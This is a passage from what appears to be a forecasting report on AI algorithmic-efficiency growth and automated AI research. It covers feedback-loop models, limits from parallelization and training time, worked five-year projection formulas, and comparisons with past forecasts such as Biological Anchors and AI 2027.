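The loop could also be stronger than these calculations suggest, because they hold hardware fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) models several research sectors that make one another more productive, and an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. Together, these effects can make growth explosive even if progress in software alone would fade. Extra hardware takes much longer to arrive than better software, because companies have to build factories and data centres.

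### Limits on dividing the work

The standard equation sets no limit on how many researchers can do useful work at once. Trammell (2026) adds such a limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by making research effort depend on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing work among them.

Better tools raise the limit. Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let a single project use more AI workers productively. There are three possibilities after full automation:

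- If that technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds, and r above 1 gives acceleration.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology being developed, progress still accelerates, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

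An r below 1 still rules out acceleration on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer establishes it. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since they can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their experiments. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

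Training time is another limit. The equation assumes that every improvement takes effect at once, but AI researchers benefit from many improvements only after someone has trained a new model, which can take three months or more. Ord shows that if this delay can't fall below some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite by a fixed date. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the seventh doubling takes less than a month. To keep that pace, the developer would have to make several doublings' worth of progress between models or improve existing models without retraining them.

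Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut a run to a third of its length and still get ten times the effective compute. When growth is very fast, a forecaster should calculate progress one model generation at a time, with a minimum length for each, instead of using the smooth equation.

### How the AI Futures model combines the inputs

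The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 calculates the feedback loop between AI and research over time instead of using a speed-up multiplier chosen beforehand. It divides research into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Coding labour, from people and AI, combines with research compute to determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how valuable each experiment is. The number and value of experiments together determine the research effort that improves software, with each improvement harder to find than the last. Better software and more training compute then produce AI that is better at both coding and taste.

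In the forecast, AI first becomes able to replace a company's whole coding staff, then matches the research taste of its best human researcher, and finally does all the research. Extra coding labour helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better taste can keep speeding up research because it lets the company make better use of the same experiments.

The team tested whether better taste alone could sustain an acceleration, with no more compute or coding labour. In the median case it could not, because each doubling of the research speed-up took 20% longer than the one before. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. This result depends on how quickly AI's taste improves, which the team estimated from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other tasks. This evidence is indirect because choosing good experiments may be quite unlike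 those tasks.

Progress can still be fast when the loop fades, because the model also lets compute grow. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 43% chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within three years. Lifland's own estimate was higher, at 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. Most of its simulations give a 1,000-fold to 10-million-fold gain in AI efficiency by 2035. Over about nine years, that averages 2-fold to 6-fold a year, no faster than many estimates of past progress. AI could therefore do nearly all the research while algorithms kept improving at close to their historical rate,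 because most of the extra effort went into finding harder ideas.

### Three shapes for the forecast

The table shows three simple paths a forecaster can use instead of building a full model. All three assume that efficiency would double once a year without AI, and that AI currently makes progress 1.6 times as fast. In the first row, this multiplier stays at 1.6. In the second, it rises towards 3, closing about 40% of the remaining gap each year. In the third, each doubling of efficiency takes 90% as long as the last.

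| Path | Gain after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 3.0-fold | 28-fold | 256-fold |
| Rising multiplier that levels off | 3.7-fold | 113-fold | 5,500-fold |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 3.1-fold | 74-fold | 40,000-fold |

After three years, the path that levels off is still ahead of the one that accelerates without limit, so a steepening trend over a year or two is weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

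Even a fixed multiplier on the rate of progress requires AI's contribution to research to keep growing, because a one-off boost raises the growth rate only temporarily. If efficiency improved at a faster but steady rate while companies used more and more AI labour, that would be evidence for a fixed multiplier.

Signs that the speed-up is levelling off would include growing queues for experiment compute, larger teams of agents that produce little more than smaller ones, and a few tasks that still need people. Spending on AI researchers would rise much faster than the gains from their work.

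Acceleration is more likely to be self-sustaining if each doubling in efficiency takes less time than the last while staff, research compute and training compute grow no faster than before. A productivity gain of more than 15% per index point would also support this conclusion. Faster growth in the capabilities index is not enough on its own, because it may only reflect companies buying more chips.

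The best central case is the multiplier that rises and then levels off, because AI is still taking on new research tasks but the laboratory data suggest that compute will limit the gains. About a quarter of simulations could use self-sustaining acceleration. That weight is a judgement, set somewhat below the AI Futures model's 38% because Ho and Whitfill's calculation gives a less favourable result. The acceleration should begin only once AI can do nearly all AI research. That could happen well before HLMI, since AI research is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success, while HLMI must also do the work of managers and scientists in other fields.

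### Experiments that could settle more of this

Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now reveal more than further analysis of historical data. They propose three kinds.

One is the trial mentioned earlier, in which teams get randomly chosen compute budgets. If teams with four times the compute found twice the gains in the same period, the exponent on compute, γλ, would be 0.5. Random assignment matters because companies normally give more compute to their most promising projects, which makes compute look more useful than it is.

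Another experiment would vary training data and algorithms separately to measure how much each has contributed. Patel and Han have since done this with small models. Ho and Whitfill suggest that if data has played a large role, a software-driven acceleration is less likely. Ho has since raised the possibility that AI could drive one by building better training material.

The third would test how reliably improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. If they do so reliably, AI researchers can make progress with small experiments, and a fixed supply of chips is less of an obstacle. This test is the hardest of the three to run, because checking the result at the frontier requires a training run that few organisations can afford.

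Trammell proposes testing how well AI agents can divide research work by giving larger and larger groups of them the same problem, such as making NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Starting every group from the same code would help separate the effect of duplicated work from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the useful size of a group can grow.

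## Putting the forecast together and checking it against past forecasts

The four choices (a baseline rate, time or compute, a race, and AI's help with research) fit into one formula. Over five years, efficiency grows by a factor of

F·b^(s·M)

- b is the baseline gain per year, without help from AI.
- s is the share of the baseline pace that remains if compute growth changes. It equals 1 − w + w·(ln c/ln c₀), where w is the weight on compute, c₀ is the past yearly growth in compute and c is the future growth.
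- M is the AI factor added up over the five years. If AI makes algorithmic progress 1.6 times as fast throughout, M is 8, so five years bring eight years' worth of unassisted progress.
- F is the one-off gain from any new race. It is 1 if the race does not intensify.

### Three cases from the end of 2026 to the end of 2031

All three cases use a baseline efficiency gain of sixfold a year, estimated from models released before late 2025, with a low value of threefold and a high value of tenfold. In each case, w is 0.5 and past compute growth is 4.1-fold a year. F is 1 because the baseline already includes the effect of the present race.

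The three cases differ in compute growth and AI help. In the first, compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year and the AI factor stays at 1.6. In the second, compute only doubles each year and the AI factor is 1.2, the low estimate for today. In the third, compute also doubles each year, but the AI factor rises from 1.6 towards 3, closing about 40% of the remaining gap each year.

In the second case, s is 0.5 + 0.5 × (ln 2/ln 4.1), or about 0.75, and M is 1.2 × 5 = 6. The exponent is about 4.47, and 6^4.47 is roughly 3,000.

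| Case | Efficiency gain by the end of 2031 | Range for a baseline of 3 to 10 | Years to a 10,000-fold rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth continues | 1.7 million-fold | 6,600 to 100 million | 2.2 (1.8 to 2.9) |
| Compute slows, AI help stays modest | 3,000-fold | 140 to 30,000 | 4.0 (3.3 to 5.5) |
| Compute slows, AI help keeps rising | 16 million-fold | 26,000 to 1.9 billion | 2.5 (2.1 to 3.5) |

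The last column gives the date of HLMI, assuming for illustration that it would take 10³⁰ FLOP with today's algorithms and that today's largest training run uses 10²⁶. If it would take ten times more compute, HLMI arrives about half a year later in the two fast cases and a year later in the slow one. The efficiency gains differ by a factor of about 5,000, but the dates are less than two years apart, so a forecaster who only needs a date can tolerate a large error in the gain.

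The first case is hard to believe through 2031. If computation per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, spending has to more than triple every year for compute to grow 4.1-fold. A developer that spent $50 billion in 2026 would be spending about $16 trillion in 2031, roughly half of American GDP. The case is useful for the next two or three years, after which compute growth has to slow.

The third case also gives a larger gain by 2031 than METR's simpler timelines model usually gives by 2035, and its high end exceeds the highest ceiling in *GATE*. A simulation should therefore sample a limit on efficiency for each run. With a ceiling of 1 million-fold, both fast cases would still reach a 10,000-fold rise in effective compute years before the slow case.

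### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one number at a time from the first case. The row for the weight on compute also assumes compute only doubles each year, because the weight makes no difference if compute keeps growing at its old rate.

| Assumption | Low and high values | Efficiency gain after 5 years | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI factor | 1.2 and 2.4 | 47,000 to 2.2 billion | 47,000 |
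| Baseline gain per year | 3 and 10 | 6,600 to 100 million | 15,000 |
| Compute growth per year | 2 and 4.1 | 44,000 to 1.7 million | 38 |
| Weight on compute | 0.75 and 0.25 | 7,100 to 270,000 | 38 |
| A new race that doubles research inputs | No and yes | 1.7 million to about 3 million | 1.8 |

The AI factor affects the result most, followed by the baseline. The choice between extrapolating over time and extrapolating with compute, which forecasters have argued about at length, matters far less here than either.

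The two largest uncertainties partly cancel out, because the two numbers together have to fit the recent pace of progress. A baseline of 6 and an AI factor of 1.6 imply that efficiency is now growing about 18-fold a year. If that total is right, a baseline of 10 would imply an AI factor of only about 1.2, and a baseline of 3 would imply a factor of 2.6. All three pairs give the same 1.7 million-fold gain over five years if the factor stays constant. A simulation that draws the two numbers independently will therefore produce too wide a range, because it will include combinations that don't fit recent progress.

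### Checking for double counting

The order of the checks matters, because each adjustment should cover only what the earlier steps left out.

1. **Baseline period.** List the release dates of the models behind the baseline. Models from 2023 onwards reflect the present race, and models from late 2025 onwards also reflect substantial help from AI.
2. **Compute path.** Write down why compute is growing. If the forecast of spending assumes a race, or large revenue from AI, the formula already turns that spending into efficiency through s.
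3. **Race.** Include only new effects that neither the baseline nor the compute path contains, such as a sudden increase in secrecy.
4. **AI help.** Remove any help that is already in the baseline, and count only extra research labour, not extra chips.

AI assistance comes last in the forecast because it overlaps with every earlier step. It already affects recent baselines, attracts money for compute, and gives companies a reason to race.

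### Removing AI help from a recent baseline

A forecaster who prefers the newest data might fit a baseline to models from 2025 and 2026 and get a 12-fold gain a year. Some of that gain already came from AI's help with research, so applying the full AI factor to it would count that help twice.

Suppose AI's factor rose evenly from 1.0 at the start of 2025 to 1.6 at the end of 2026, an average of 1.3. The factor multiplies the exponential growth rate, so the forecaster has to divide the logarithm:

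ln 12/1.3 = 1.91, and e^1.91 = 6.8

The unassisted baseline is 6.8-fold a year. Dividing 12 by 1.3 directly would give 9.2, which is too high. An AI factor of 1.6 raises the baseline to 21-fold a year, or about 4.4 million-fold over five years. Starting from the uncorrected 12-fold a year would instead give 53-fold a year and 430 million-fold over five years, making the five-year forecast about 100 times too high.

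Keeping the 12-fold rate and applying only the increase in AI help, by raising 12 to the power of 1.6/1.3, also gives the corrected answer of 21-fold a year. Either way, the average for AI help has to cover the months when researchers were working on the models, before their release. Using today's factor of 1.6 for the whole period would remove too much and give an unassisted rate of only 4.7-fold a year.

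### Cotra's 2020 forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*. It estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, mostly by comparison with the human brain and evolution, and then projected when someone could afford that much. The median date was around 2050. In most versions of the estimate, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, a gain of roughly 30% a year.

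Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with later measurements by Epoch AI. Algorithms improved about threefold a year, which compounds to about 243-fold over five years, compared with less than fourfold at Cotra's rate. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that gap came from faster algorithmic progress and the rest from faster growth in physical compute.

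Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained yet. A transformative model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and language.

That adjustment went in the wrong direction, but it explains only about a third of the error in the yearly rate, since even the original 16 months would have given just 1.7-fold a year. The larger problem, as Astral Codex Ten points out, was relying on one easy target, where progress looks slower than at the frontier.

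Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed this at the time and asked how far anyone should trust the number. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, objected that the model used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress instead of ranges that could change over time. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

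Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept a similar structure but added AI's help with research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into the model, which moved the date to 2030. Correcting the inputs changed the forecast more than adding AI's help with research did.

Later models share some of Cotra's assumptions. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both Davidson's model and *GATE* took their compute requirement from the same method. If these models agree on a date, that is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

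### The 2021 model and AI 2027

The MTAIR team's 2021 description gives a rule for projecting efficiency but no rate, so the accuracy of a forecast depends on what a user would have entered. With the 16-month halving time available then, the projected five-year gain would have been about 13-fold, far below the 243-fold gain implied by the later rate of threefold per year. A careful user could still have projected a higher figure, because the rule called for upward adjustments for a race and for AI help with research, both of which have since happened.

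The assumption that data and algorithms are separate has held up worst, because much of the measured progress in algorithmic efficiency has come from better data.

AI 2027 made the opposite error about AI's help with research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded the first year of its own forecast and found that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. Compute grew mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

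AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because the team had overestimated the effect at the start. By the end of 2025, the team's estimate of the speedup had only reached about the level originally assumed for the start of the scenario. The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. That is above this report's central factor of 1.6 but within its range of 1.2 to 2.4, so the prediction may still turn out close.

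The 65% figure is an average by category, which the graders used because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The scenario originally placed takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, in 2027. A simple projection at 65% of the original pace moved it to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

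### Forecasters on a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on other forecasting questions. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports the probabilities they gave that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would rise as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

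The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought that physical compute was unlikely to accelerate sharply, and that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to speed up.

The survey also asked how the chances would change if AI beat human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. Success on day-long research tasks would have changed their forecasts little, because many already expected it by 2027. Experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

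None of the three cases above comes close to the threshold. If compute used to grow 4.1-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, the exponential growth rate of effective compute in the first case is only about 1.3 times what it was before. If compute growth didn't speed up, AI would have to speed up algorithmic progress about 4.6-fold, averaged over 2027 and 2028, to make overall progress three times as fast. That would probably require self-sustaining acceleration, which the three cases leave out.

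The sample was tiny, and participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. METR also saw signs that some participants understood effective compute differently. The medians are a reason to keep a fast scenario in the simulation, but they are too weak as evidence to determine its exact weight.

### What forecasters got wrong in 2025 and 2026

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

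Epoch AI found a more mixed record in a survey of 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their forecasts were close on several benchmarks but far too low on revenue. Most respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
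| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

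The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result formally. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

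Todd traces the slow forecasts to a choice that anyone projecting efficiency also faces. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or progress would return to its older pace. Todd often chose a point halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. Todd also read benchmark scores in percentage points, although on a curve of this kind a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

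These results support giving a new, faster trend more weight once it has lasted a year or two. But the forecasts all cover roughly the same 18 months, so one unexpected change could have made most of them wrong at once. They are also forecasts of capability and revenue, which depend on compute as well as algorithms. Forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, which suggests that fast benchmark progress is an imperfect guide to progress towards something as broad as HLMI.

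### When to revise the forecast

The Epoch AI capabilities index can help show which of the three cases is happening. Suppose today's conditions produce its recent rise of about 15 points a year, and the index keeps rising in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. It would then keep rising 15 points a year in the first case and about 8 in the second. In the third case, it would rise 11 points in the first year, 13 the next and 15 the year after, as growing help from AI makes up for slower growth in compute.

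After one year, the second and third cases would differ by only about three points. Anthropic's Mythos was roughly five points ahead of schedule on the company's own index, so a deviation by a single model could easily mask that difference. After two years the gap would be about nine points, which would be much harder to mistake for chance.

Quarterly checks are enough for the index, METR's time horizons, company revenue and new estimates of AI's effect on research. Revenue matters mainly for the compute path, because it pays for chips. The forecaster should wait for at least two or three major releases, preferably from different companies, before changing the baseline, and refit the whole model once a year.

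The price of renting chips is also worth watching. Todd notes that it used to fall about 30% a year but rose 30% in four months in early 2026. The price could rise because AI workers have become more valuable, so companies will pay more for the chips that run them. It could also rise because chips are scarce, which would be a reason to lower the compute path. The forecaster therefore needs to check how many chips manufacturers are shipping before deciding which way to revise.

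Some events justify a revision at once:

- **A company publishes the training compute of several frontier models.** The forecaster can then separate efficiency from compute directly and should refit the baseline.
- **Governments or companies limit compute or research.** This changes the compute path, and perhaps staff as well.
- **AI completes open-ended research projects lasting a month as well as good human researchers do.** The AI factor should rise, and self-sustaining acceleration should get more weight.
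- **A new design shows a growing advantage at several scales.** This is a reason to add a jump in efficiency, as the transformer would have required in 2017.
- **A careful trial finds that AI helps researchers much less than they report.** The AI factor should fall, and the unassisted baseline should rise if the measured total has not changed.
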